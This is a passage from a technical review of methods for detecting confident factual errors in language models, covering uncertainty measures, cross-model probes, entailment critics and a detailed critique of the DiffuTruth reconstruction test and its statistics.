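3. **Certainty.** They score the wrong answer by the probability of its first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, or by semantic entropy, and compare the score with a threshold.

Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each consistently answered about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions correctly and failed all six attempts on about 30%. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, they consistently answered about a third correctly. Few questions fell between these two groups.

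With the altered prompts, the models then gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Some of these prompts were benign. Llama-3.1-8B could correctly name the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when prompted to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

Between 9% and 43% of these errors were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The range in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* was 10% to 40%. These percentages are shares of an already small group. When the base version of Mistral-7B is scored by token probability, confident errors despite knowledge make up roughly 1% of the questions it knows the answer to on TriviaQA and 4% on Natural Questions.

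"Certain" also has a weaker meaning here than in the work of Huang and colleagues. An answer counts as certain if it passes the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones, which in one setting for Mistral-7B was a probability of 0.5. Instruction-tuned models were more confident in their errors than base models. In that Mistral setting, about a fifth of the base model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned model's had 0.9 or more. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so.

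One reason to doubt the knowledge test is that it gives the model three worked examples while the altered prompts give it only one, so some answers may have changed because the model had fewer examples. To check whether errors made despite knowledge differ from those made from ignorance, Simhi and colleagues tried steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's activations to push it towards true answers. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge but only 5% to 7% of those made from ignorance. The two groups seem to differ, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

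*HACK* found that confident errors recurred across different prompts more often than other errors did. For base Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Overlap is the number of shared cases divided by the number that occur under either prompt. Rewording the question is therefore less likely to change the errors that tests most need to catch, though even these usually changed.

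None of these studies measures what share of all confident errors comes from each of the two causes. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors on PopQA were most frequent for subjects with low to moderate numbers of Wikipedia readers, which suggests that ignorance causes many of them.

### False claims that follow other false claims

In a longer answer, the model builds on what it has already written, so one false claim can lead to another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Qwen3 models write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. In answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the 8B model made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one and 50% of the time after an unsupported one.

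Chakrabarti then compared the semantic entropy of the false claim that starts a run with that of the false claims that follow it directly.

| Model | First false claim | False claims that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

The entropy was 28% to 34% lower for claims that followed an earlier mistake, and there were nearly four times as many of them. A likely reason is that the model continues from the mistake as if it were true. If a biography has already given the wrong birthplace, the possible next sentences may all name the same school in the wrong city.

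Chakrabarti's explanation compares the model with a stronger one. For each candidate token x, let

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x),

where p is the model's probability and q is the stronger model's. The average of δ over the tokens the model might write measures how far the two models disagree overall, and its variance measures how unevenly they disagree from token to token. When a false claim begins, both rise, and so does the model's own entropy. The entropy then loses half of its rise within a single token, while the disagreement takes about three to five. For a few words the model looks sure of itself and the stronger model still disagrees.

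By definition, a model's own probabilities can't reveal its disagreement with another model. The experiment only partly answers whether this limitation makes detectors fail. It compares false claims with other false claims, so it doesn't give an AUROC for separating false claims from true ones. Chakrabarti presents it as evidence about a mechanism, not as a comparison of detectors.

### Checking with a second model

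Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-14B made. This is presumably partly because the Llama model is five times as large and knows more of the answers. But *HACK* found that even pairs of models of similar size shared only 9% to 16% of the errors that either model made on facts that both knew.

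Tan and colleagues' remedy is a cross-model probe. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's activations to predict whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines this with an ordinary probe on the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe.

They choose λ, a number between 0 and 1, by trying values on a separate set of answers. On self-consistent errors, the combined probe had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 when trained and tested on the same question collection, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for the ordinary probe. When trained on one collection and tested on the other, the combined probe had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.69 to 0.79 for the ordinary probe. The verifier only has to read the answer once, which takes much less compute than sampling ten more.

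The choice of verifier helps to explain the gain. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, the ordinary probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3B Llama model as the verifier raised this to 0.845, and adding the 70B one raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, so the detector used only the verifier's activations and no longer measured the first model's uncertainty. It tested whether those activations resembled the ones seen when an answer is wrong, and the larger model may simply be able to answer the question correctly. Small verifiers also helped, but these results don't show how well the method would work on the largest models, which have no larger model to check them. The method also needs training answers labelled right or wrong and access to the verifier's activations.

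### Do these measures only cluster answers?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the problem extends beyond a few bad scores, because mainstream uncertainty measures for language models only do clustering. That is, they sort things into groups by similarity, without any outside information about which groups are right. Semantic entropy does this explicitly, while other methods link similar answers in a network and estimate how many separate groups it contains. In an example from their slides, a model is asked three times for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" each time. The answers form a perfect cluster but are wrong, since the capital is Canberra.

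The criticism is clearly correct for semantic entropy but less convincing for P(True). Chen and colleagues argue that P(True) clusters implicitly, citing a plot of the model's activations in which answers with high and low scores fall in separate regions. But a perfect detector of false claims could produce the same plot.

Chen and colleagues' own data also suggest that the measures aren't interchangeable. They compared the 10% of science questions that each measure rated most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B. The overlap between the semantic entropy and P(True) selections was 0.08, where two random selections would average about 0.05. They take this as a sign that the measures are unreliable, which may be right, but such a low overlap would also be surprising if the two measured the same thing. In tests by Tan and colleagues, P(True) kept some ability to detect self-consistent errors when semantic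 entropy had none.

The best objection to the paper, which it discusses, is that uncertainty measures concern what the model believes, not what is true. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a good measure should show high confidence, and the fault is in the model. Chen and colleagues answer that such a measure is useless as a safeguard, and that researchers already grade these measures by whether they separate right answers from wrong ones.

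That answer rebuts the claim that semantic entropy is a general test of truth, but Farquhar and colleagues never made that claim. It is a mistake to trust a model's answer because its entropy is low, though high entropy is still a good reason to distrust one.

Chen and colleagues are more convincing when they propose a stricter way to grade detectors. They would allow very few false alarms, for example one per thousand correct answers, and count how many errors the detector still catches. By that standard, the version of semantic entropy that counts answers would catch essentially no self-consistent errors. These errors score 0, as do many correct answers, so any threshold that flagged the errors would flag those answers too. Chen and colleagues exempt some methods from their criticism, including classifiers trained on answers marked right or wrong. The cross-model probe is one such classifier.

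### The models of late 2026

Except for the GPT-4.1 figure, all these measurements come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and most come from models with fewer than 15 billion. They don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

Factuality benchmarks give indirect evidence about confident errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* consists of difficult factual questions and penalises wrong answers, so a model does better to decline when it is unsure. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a score of 0 means equal numbers of each. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. In a 2026 ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with 67% of its answers correct, which implies that about 24% were wrong. Later, a year after the launch, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 with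 79% correct, which implies about 12% wrong.

The models are clearly making fewer mistakes when they could have declined to answer. The index doesn't measure how probable the remaining wrong answers were, or whether the model would repeat them. If the pattern that Tan and colleagues found in smaller models also holds here, the errors that disappeared were mostly ones that varied between repeated answers, and semantic entropy would detect a smaller share of the remaining errors.

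## How does an entailment critic judge a change of meaning?

In *The Energy of Falsehood*, Gautam, Talreja and Jha (2026) corrupt a claim with noise, have a model reconstruct it, and use an entailment critic to measure how much the meaning has changed between the two versions. In their example, the model reconstructs the false claim "The Roman Empire fell in 2020" with the date 476. The test works only if the critic detects changes like this one and ignores rewording that keeps the meaning.

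### Premise and hypothesis

Researchers call the critic's first text the premise and the second the hypothesis. The critic outputs three probabilities, for entailment, neutral and contradiction, which add up to 1.

Researchers usually build a critic by training a small pretrained model, such as DeBERTa, on pairs of texts that people have labelled. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.05 when p is 0.95.

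The critic learns the conventions of whoever labelled its training pairs. Under the labelling scheme in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), a clash of dates or exact quantities is a contradiction, but a different person in the same role is only neutral, unless the two versions cannot both be true. Annotators also disagree with one another. *MERGE* (2025) reprints a pair from MultiNLI, a standard collection, in which the premise describes a 1994 poll about a news programme and the hypothesis dates the poll to 1984. Three of the five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction, so the official label is entailment. The critics tested in *MERGE* never labelled variants of the pair as entailment.

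Swapping the premise and the hypothesis can change the verdict. Suppose the original claim is "The Roman Empire fell in 476 after a revolt" and the reconstruction is "The Roman Empire fell in 476". The original entails the reconstruction, but the reconstruction is neutral towards the original because it doesn't mention a revolt. Gautam and colleagues use the original as the premise, so their critic should accept a reconstruction that loses a detail and label one that adds a detail as neutral. Methods that compare a claim with further samples often use the claim as the hypothesis, which reverses these verdicts.

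An entailment critic may detect a contradiction in one direction but miss it in the other, even though contradiction is logically symmetric. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2026) gives an example in which SOLAR, a language model, judged statements about a clinical trial with a 21-day treatment cycle. SOLAR accepted statements that gave the cycle as 28, 30 or 31 days, perhaps because these are the lengths of months, and rejected the other values tried between 26 and 34. When the researchers changed the number in the trial report instead, SOLAR accepted the statement every time, even if the number was nonsensical.

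### Why embeddings miss a changed date

"The Roman Empire fell in 476" and "The Roman Empire fell in 2020" share a topic and five of their six words. An embedding model processes each sentence separately, and the two embeddings will probably be close together. A critic processes both sentences at once, so it can compare 476 with 2020 directly, and it has learned from pairs in which a changed date makes a contradiction. (Strictly, the sentences contradict each other only if both are about the same fall, which annotators normally assume.)

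*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200. Each question came with two candidate answers that differed only in the number, such as 220 and 180. The correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did no better than guessing on four-digit numbers, which include most years.

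Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found that similarity between embeddings tends to follow spelling more than quantity. Two of the most popular models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Across 24 models, embeddings ranked 68% of pairs of measurements correctly on average, and the best model reached 75%.

Negation can also leave embeddings almost unchanged. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. A detector based on this similarity would rate the negation as the smaller change.

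### Three scores for the same verdict

A critic's three probabilities can be turned into a score in several ways.

- **Contradiction** uses only the probability that the reconstruction contradicts the claim. Gautam and colleagues call this semantic energy.
- **Lack of entailment** is one minus the probability of entailment, which equals neutral plus contradiction. *HalluScan* (2026) averages this over the claims in an answer.
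- **Two-way entailment** counts two texts as equivalent only if each entails the other. *BEACON* (2026) requires a probability of at least 0.5 in both directions.

The table shows how the scores differ on four reconstructions of "The Roman Empire fell in 2020", with the original claim as the premise. The reconstructions and probabilities are invented.

| Reconstruction | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Lack of entailment | Two-way verdict |
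|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome's empire collapsed in 2020 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Same |
| The Roman Empire fell | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Changed |
| The Roman Empire fell in 476 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Changed |
| The Roman Empire built long roads | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.98 | Changed |

All three scores detect the new date. Only the two-way test detects the missing date, because "The Roman Empire fell" doesn't entail that it fell in 2020. The sentence about roads drifts off the subject and gets 0.08 for contradiction and 0.98 for lack of entailment, so whether the test treats the drift as a warning depends on the score used.

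Whether to measure lack of entailment or contradiction depends on the model that reconstructs the claims. If it drifts off the subject equally often with true and false claims, the drift is not evidence about truth, and measuring lack of entailment will produce false alarms. Measuring contradiction misses useful evidence if the model drifts more often with false claims.

SelfCheckGPT leaves out the neutral probability, so its formula would give the sentence about roads a contradiction score of 0.08 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.80. If the two probabilities were swapped, the score would be 0.20. The score for an irrelevant sentence can therefore depend on a tiny difference between two probabilities that are both close to zero.

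*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on real answers. The researchers split long answers from five models into claims and used a critic to compare each claim with ten further samples. Over the ten combinations of model and question set, the mean AUROC was 0.73 for entailment, 0.70 with the neutral probability left out, and 0.66 for contradiction alone. Entailment scored highest in every combination.

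That result may not carry over to reconstructions. A neutral verdict on a sample often means that the model didn't mention the claim when it answered again, which is a reason to doubt the claim, but a reconstruction may get a neutral verdict only because the noise destroyed too much of the sentence.

### Where critics go wrong

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that standard entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", struggle with different date formats, and wrongly match dates that are close together. A critic that fails to match "20" with "twenty" would mark a faithful reconstruction as altered, and one that matches nearby dates would miss a real change. The paper addresses these errors by converting numbers and dates to a standard format before comparing them.

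Swapped names and other details are easier to catch if the score is based on entailment. *Beyond Questions* (2026) took 3,065 facts from Wikipedia and replaced a detail in each with the corresponding detail for another subject. An entailment judge with access to Wikipedia passages accepted only 2.2% of the altered facts. When the same judge checked facts stated by 20 language models, it labelled real errors, such as wrong birth dates, as contradictions. But it labelled most of the facts it did not accept as neutral, which the paper attributes to limits of the benchmark, such as missing passages. Counting every neutral verdict as an error would therefore have produced many false alarms.

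In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) rewrote summaries in seven ways meant to keep them accurate, including the use of logically equivalent negations. Scores from the two metrics based on standard entailment models shifted moderately, especially when the rewriting added negations or compressed the summary. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and an entailment model checked them, so some of the shifts may reflect real changes in meaning that the check missed.

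Critics can also treat a claim as entailed when the text mentions it without asserting it. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found high entailment scores for statements that treated accusations or expected events as facts. In one of its texts, a man anticipates cold weather on his trip, which doesn't establish that the weather was cold.

An entailment critic is more likely to miss an error in a long text. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, applied a critic to whole news articles and their summaries. It caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries, and 83% of those it flagged were unfaithful. When they split the summaries into single claims and compared these with article passages of various lengths, the critic caught at least 96% of the unfaithful summaries,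 but only 58% to 64% of those it flagged were unfaithful. Part of this trade-off comes from their rule that a summary is flagged if any one of its claims fails. A test that reconstructs one short claim at a time should be less affected by text length.

Critics have no single error rate, but audits of short answers give a rough idea. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small entailment model to group answers with the same meaning. In an audit of 200 merged pairs, the model clearly should not have merged 8%. The audit didn't count pairs that the model had wrongly kept apart.

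### The Semantic Illusion

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested embeddings and critics on hallucinations written by language models. Here a hallucination is an answer that the source document doesn't support, so the test measures faithfulness to documents, not truth about the world. Sinha set the threshold for each score to catch about 95% of the hallucinations, then counted how many faithful answers it also flagged. The table shows the results on HaluEval, a collection of answers from ChatGPT.

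| Method | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 94.5% | 100% |
| One entailment model | 94.2% | 100% |
| Two entailment models combined | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0% | 7% |

Sinha also made artificial hallucinations by swapping answers between questions. A combination of embedding and entailment scores caught 96% of these with no false alarms. A detector can therefore catch nearly all crude errors like these and still be useless on plausible ones.

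The judge's 7% is not directly comparable with the other figures, because the judge caught far fewer hallucinations. Sinha estimates that embeddings would still flag about 78% of the faithful answers if their threshold were relaxed to catch 67% of the hallucinations. That is worse than guessing, since flagging 67% of all answers at random would flag only 67% of the faithful ones.

Sinha concludes that the failure is fundamental to semantic similarity, including entailment scores. The evidence is strong for embeddings but weaker for entailment, because combining two critics removed many of the false alarms. However, a false alarm rate of 57% is still far too high for practical use.

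### Language models as critics

A large language model can act as the critic if prompted to judge whether one text follows from another. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) compared three such models with a DeBERTa critic on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Each method had the same five sentences of evidence and had to answer "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". Qwen3 8B had a macro-F1 of 0.79, Llama 3.1 8B 0.72, Mistral 7B 0.64 and the DeBERTa critic 0.32. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the results across labels.

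Much of that gap probably comes from the scoring rule. The researchers left out the critic's neutral probability, rescaled the support and contradiction probabilities to add up to 1, and accepted whichever reached 0.52. The critic could therefore return "not enough evidence", the correct answer for half of the claims, only when both values were between 0.48 and 0.52. It also had to judge each sentence of evidence separately, while the language models could combine all five.

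Oukelmoun and colleagues got the opposite result with a different setup. On news summaries, their critic scored an F1 of 0.73 to 0.77 after a language model split each summary into claims. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, used as judges that reasoned step by step, scored 0.32 and 0.59. Both models were compressed, which may have hurt their reasoning. The critic has 435 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the judges, and fits in less than a gigabyte of memory.

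Language models and small entailment models perform similarly as critics when grouping short answers. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a language model's agreement with human labels on pairs of answers was 0.84 in one setting and 0.80 in another, while a small entailment model's was 0.85 and 0.89. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found language models to be about 94% accurate at this task.

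Stronger models are only slightly better judges. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model, with five cheap "decision models", which return a verdict and its probability instead of writing text. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors caught and the share of sound responses passed. *pplx* was the best decision model in all three rows and also the cheapest.

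| Type of error | *pplx* | gpt-6-sol | Cost of gpt-6-sol relative to *pplx* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 81.6% | 210 times |
| Conflicts with a supplied source | 82.7% | 82.7% | 120 times |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 77.1% | 170 times |

Two critics with equal accuracy can make very different mistakes. On conflicts with a source, *pplx* missed 31.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound responses, while the larger model missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. In a reconstruction test, a critic that erred like *pplx* would overlook many real changes of meaning, and one that erred like the larger model would report many that had not happened.

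A large language model's judgment can also draw on information from its training. When it compares the 2020 and 476 versions of the claim about Rome, information about the correct date may influence its answer. The test could then detect false claims even if the reconstruction contributed nothing. Researchers can check for this by giving the judge only the original claim and measuring how well it detects false ones. *NumPert* (2025) found related errors when language models checked claims with altered numbers. The models often treated a minus sign as a typing error, and when a number was masked, they tended to fill it in from the evidence instead of judging the claim as written.

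### Disagreement is not falsehood

A critic should report a contradiction if the true claim "The Roman Empire fell in 476" comes back as "fell in 2020", just as it does when 2020 comes back as 476. The score shows that the two texts disagree, but not which is wrong. Both would be wrong if 2020 came back as 1720.

Giving the critic evidence changes what the score means. If the premise is a reliable encyclopedia article, a contradiction is a good reason to think the claim is false. But Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that even then, the score measures consistency with the source, which may be mistaken.

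When the critic has no evidence to check claims against, the test can detect false claims only if the model that reconstructs them changes them more often than true ones, or in a different way. If that model has learned the false date in a claim, it may restore the claim exactly, and even a perfect critic will find no change.

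## Does a false claim change when it is corrupted and reconstructed?

DiffuTruth, the test that Gautam and colleagues presented at a fact-checking workshop in March 2026, rests on the hypothesis that a model reconstructing a corrupted claim will restore it if it was true and change it if it was false. The researchers picture all possible sentences as a landscape, with true claims at the bottom of valleys and false claims on the slopes. Noise pushes a claim a short way from its place, and the model then moves it downhill. A true claim should return to where it started, while a false one should end up in a nearby valley, so that "The Roman Empire fell in 2020" comes back as "The Roman Empire fell in 476".

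"Downhill" here means towards text that is more probable under the model. The model learns an approximation of ∇ log p(x), the direction in which the probability of a text x rises fastest. That expression doesn't refer to truth, so Gautam and colleagues train the model only on claims that people have marked as true. They expect it to learn which claims are true, but it could instead learn how true claims are usually worded.

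### How a diffusion model restores text

Chatbots usually write one token after another, whereas a diffusion model starts from noise and refines the whole text at once over many steps. In the common version that *Smoothie* (2025) describes, a program turns each token into its embedding and gradually adds Gaussian noise until almost nothing of the text remains. The model learns to reverse this process. To produce text, it removes the noise step by step, and the program then replaces each finished embedding with the token whose embedding is closest.

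Gautam and colleagues use DiffuSeq, a diffusion model that they call "discrete" although it adds noise to continuous embeddings. According to *FlowLM* (2026), DiffuSeq is trained to minimise the squared distance between the clean embeddings and the model's estimate of them, plus a penalty for converting embeddings back into the wrong words.

DiffuSeq was designed for tasks with two texts, a source and a target, and it adds noise only to the target. DiffuTruth has one text, the claim, and Gautam and colleagues don't specify what they supply as the source. If the source were the claim itself, the model could copy the clean text.

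### From a claim to a score

The procedure has four steps.

1. **Embed.** The program converts the claim x into embeddings, written z₀.
2. **Add noise.** It jumps to step 500 of a 1,000-step noise schedule:

   z₅₀₀ = √ᾱ₅₀₀ × z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ₅₀₀) × ε

   Here ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ is a number that falls from nearly 1 at the start of the schedule to nearly 0 at the end.
3. **Denoise.** The diffusion model removes the noise, which gives a reconstructed claim x̂. It does this in 50 sampling steps to save time.
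4. **Score.** An entailment critic, a small DeBERTa model, compares the two versions. The semantic energy is the probability it gives to contradiction:

   E(x) = P(contradiction | x, x̂)

A high energy is a sign that the claim is false. (Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use the same name for a different measure, which scores groups of sampled answers from the language model's raw outputs and reconstructs nothing.)

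Step 500 is the halfway point of the noise schedule, not 50% noise as Gautam and colleagues describe it. How much of the claim survives at that step depends on the schedule. They list a square-root schedule in their table of settings and a linear one in their implementation notes, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess which is right. According to *Meta-DiffuB* (2024), the square-root schedule is the usual one for DiffuSeq. In its standard form, it multiplies the claim's embeddings by 0.54 and the noise by 0.84 at step 500. The linear schedule multiplies them by 0.28 and 0.96, which leaves a much fainter trace of the claim.

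### The hybrid score

Gautam and colleagues also combine the energy with the confidence of an entailment classifier:

hybrid score = λ × classifier confidence + (1 − λ) × (1 − E)

A higher hybrid score means the claim is more likely to be true, and λ is the classifier's weight. The paper uses λ = 0.5. If the classifier gives a claim a confidence of 0.9 and the energy is 0.8, the hybrid score is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. If the energy is only 0.1, the score is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90.

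The reconstruction can therefore correct the classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly ranks a false claim above a true one, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. If their energies are 0.8 and 0.1, the hybrid scores are 0.55 and 0.80, which ranks the true claim higher. If the energies were swapped, the reconstruction would make the mistake worse.

The classifier is another small DeBERTa, which compares the claim with the sentence "This is a true statement" without any evidence. This is an odd use of an entailment model, because the relation between the two sentences doesn't depend on facts such as the date Rome fell.

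### The claims

The training claims and half of the test claims come from FEVER, a large fact-checking collection. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built it by having annotators write short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them, for example by negating them or swapping one person for another. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information to judge. Gautam and colleagues trained their diffusion model on 20,000 supported claims, starting from the weights of BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. They tested it on 500 supported and 500 refuted claims.

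They call the method unsupervised because it needs no false claims for training. It does need people to pick out the true ones.

Most of the facts in the test were probably absent from the model's FEVER training, because Thorne and colleagues took the training and test claims from different Wikipedia pages. If the test included the date of Rome's fall, the model would have to rely mainly on BERT's original training, which included Wikipedia. A true claim about an obscure person might be as unfamiliar to the model as a false one.

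The other 1,000 test claims come from HoVer, where checking a claim takes facts from two to four Wikipedia articles. One example is the claim that the racing driver Trevor Bayne drives a car model introduced for model year 2006. The diffusion model was not trained on HoVer, so these claims test whether the method also works on new material.

"False" also has a looser meaning in *HoVer*. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) merged refuted claims and claims with too little information into one label, "not supported", because annotators could not reliably tell them apart. They discuss the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film with an American director. Their evidence mentions only a film by an English director, and since Bale could have made another film that year, the proper label is "not enough information". He did make another, *The Fighter*, whose director, David O. Russell, is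 American. The claim is therefore true, but a claim like this would count as false in the DiffuTruth test.

### The results

| Score | AUROC on FEVER | AUROC on HoVer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reconstruction error | 0.541 | 0.589 |
| Semantic energy | 0.640 | 0.566 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| Hybrid | 0.725 | 0.566 |

Raw reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original and reconstructed embeddings, with no critic involved.

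On FEVER, semantic energy is clearly better than guessing, which is some support for the idea that false claims change more. But it is well short of the classifier, which reconstructs nothing. (The introduction of Gautam and colleagues puts the energy's AUROC at "0.70+", but their results consistently give 0.640.)

The hybrid scored 0.015 higher than the classifier. It judged 66.1% of the FEVER claims correctly, compared with 64.5% for the classifier. Each claim took about 143 milliseconds with diffusion sampling and 76 with DeBERTa.

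The HoVer results are the basis for the paper's larger claim that stability under noise is a more robust sign of truth than whatever the classifier responds to. Energy fell from 0.640 to 0.566 and the classifier from 0.710 to 0.525. Energy held up better, but it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Raw reconstruction error scored 0.589 on HoVer, which is higher than energy, but the difference of 0.023 is small enough to be chance, so it is safer to treat the two as about equal there. Gautam and colleagues introduced the critic because they thought raw error mostly reflected syntax, yet the critic did not help on the collection that was supposed to show the method's strength. Adding the classifier to the energy made no difference on HoVer either.

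Gautam and colleagues attribute the classifier's fall to severe overfitting to FEVER's simple sentences. But if the classifier is zero-shot, as they also write, it had no training for this task and can't have overfitted to those sentences. The diffusion model was the one trained on FEVER.

### How the settings affect the result

The hybrid's score depends heavily on the amount of noise.

| Noising step | Hybrid's AUROC on FEVER |
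|---|---|
| 100 | 0.665 |
| 250 | 0.682 |
| 500 | 0.725 |
| 750 | 0.658 |
| 900 | 0.612 |

The classifier alone scores 0.710, so adding the reconstruction made the detector worse at four of the five noise levels. A dip at high noise is expected, because little of the claim is left to reconstruct. The dip at step 100, where the noise is light, is harder to explain. If light noise left every claim intact, the energies would all be about the same, and the hybrid would rank claims as the classifier does and score 0.710. The lower score means the energies varied even with light noise, in ways that had little to do with truth.

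The weight λ matters less.

| λ | 0 (just the energy) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (just the classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid's AUROC on FEVER | 0.640 | 0.698 | 0.725 | 0.719 | 0.710 |

These figures form a smooth curve that peaks in the middle, as you'd expect if the two scores carried partly different information. This is the paper's best evidence that reconstruction adds information.

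However, both sets of tuning results contain the headline figure of 0.725. Gautam and colleagues write that they chose λ by its validation performance, but they describe no validation set. They appear to have tried several settings on the 1,000 test claims and reported the best. Choosing settings this way inflates the result, which could account for the entire advantage of 0.015. They could easily have tuned on FEVER's development set instead, which contains 6,666 supported and refuted claims.

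### The significance tests

Gautam and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and compared the methods with paired t-tests. They report t = 3.87 and p = 0.007 for the hybrid against the classifier on FEVER. If the test used the three runs, it has two degrees of freedom and p should be about 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Getting p = 0.007 from the same t value would require seven or eight runs.

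| Comparison | t | Reported p | p with three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid and classifier, FEVER | 3.87 | 0.007 | 0.061 |
| Hybrid and energy, FEVER | 4.21 | 0.005 | 0.052 |
| Energy and classifier, HoVer | 5.13 | below 0.001 | 0.036 |

One of the t values is also inconsistent with the other results. The hybrid and the energy differ by 0.085 on FEVER, and their standard deviations over the runs are 0.007 and 0.011. The standard deviation of the difference can't be more than the sum of these, 0.018, so with three runs t must be at least 8, but the reported value is 4.21. Perhaps the tests used other data, but Gautam and colleagues don't describe any.

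The choice of test claims also adds uncertainty. With 500 true and 500 false claims, an AUROC near 0.71 has a standard error of about 0.016, slightly more than the hybrid's advantage over the classifier. Some of that error cancels when both methods score the same claims. Even so, the FEVER result suggests at most that the hybrid may be slightly better.

### What "confidently wrong" means here

Gautam and colleagues didn't test DiffuTruth on confident errors by language models, the problem they present it as a remedy for. People wrote the FEVER and HoVer claims, so no language model had asserted them with high probability or repeated them across samples. The hybrid score uses the entailment classifier's confidence, and the "overconfident predictions" it is supposed to correct are also the classifier's.

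Even for the classifier, they don't score the confident errors separately, for instance by testing whether energy distinguishes false claims from true claims that the classifier rated just as highly. The small overall gain could come from these errors or from claims the classifier was unsure about.

They also don't compare DiffuTruth with any confidence measure from a language model, such as P(True) or the probability of the claim's words. They expect these measures to fail because a false claim can be fluent and therefore probable. That is sometimes true, but it doesn't mean the measures fail on average. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested them on about 6,000 true and false English statements covering six topics.

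| Confidence measure | AUROC on English statements |
|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.618 |
| Probability of the words | 0.725 |
| P(True), rescaled against "False" | 0.744 |
| Contrastive likelihood | 0.778 |

The contrastive measure is the work of Srey and colleagues. It asks how much more probable the same claim is after a description of factual statements than after a description of non-factual ones:

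evidence = log q(claim | factual) − log q(claim | non-factual)

Anything that makes the claim probable in both cases, such as common words or smooth grammar, tends to cancel out. The comparison targets the fluency problem directly and needs no noise, diffusion model or critic.

The plain word probability scores 0.725, the same as the DiffuTruth hybrid, but on a different collection, so the methods aren't necessarily equally good. Still, the result shows that a simple confidence measure can be a serious competitor on claims of this general kind, and DiffuTruth has not yet been compared with one.

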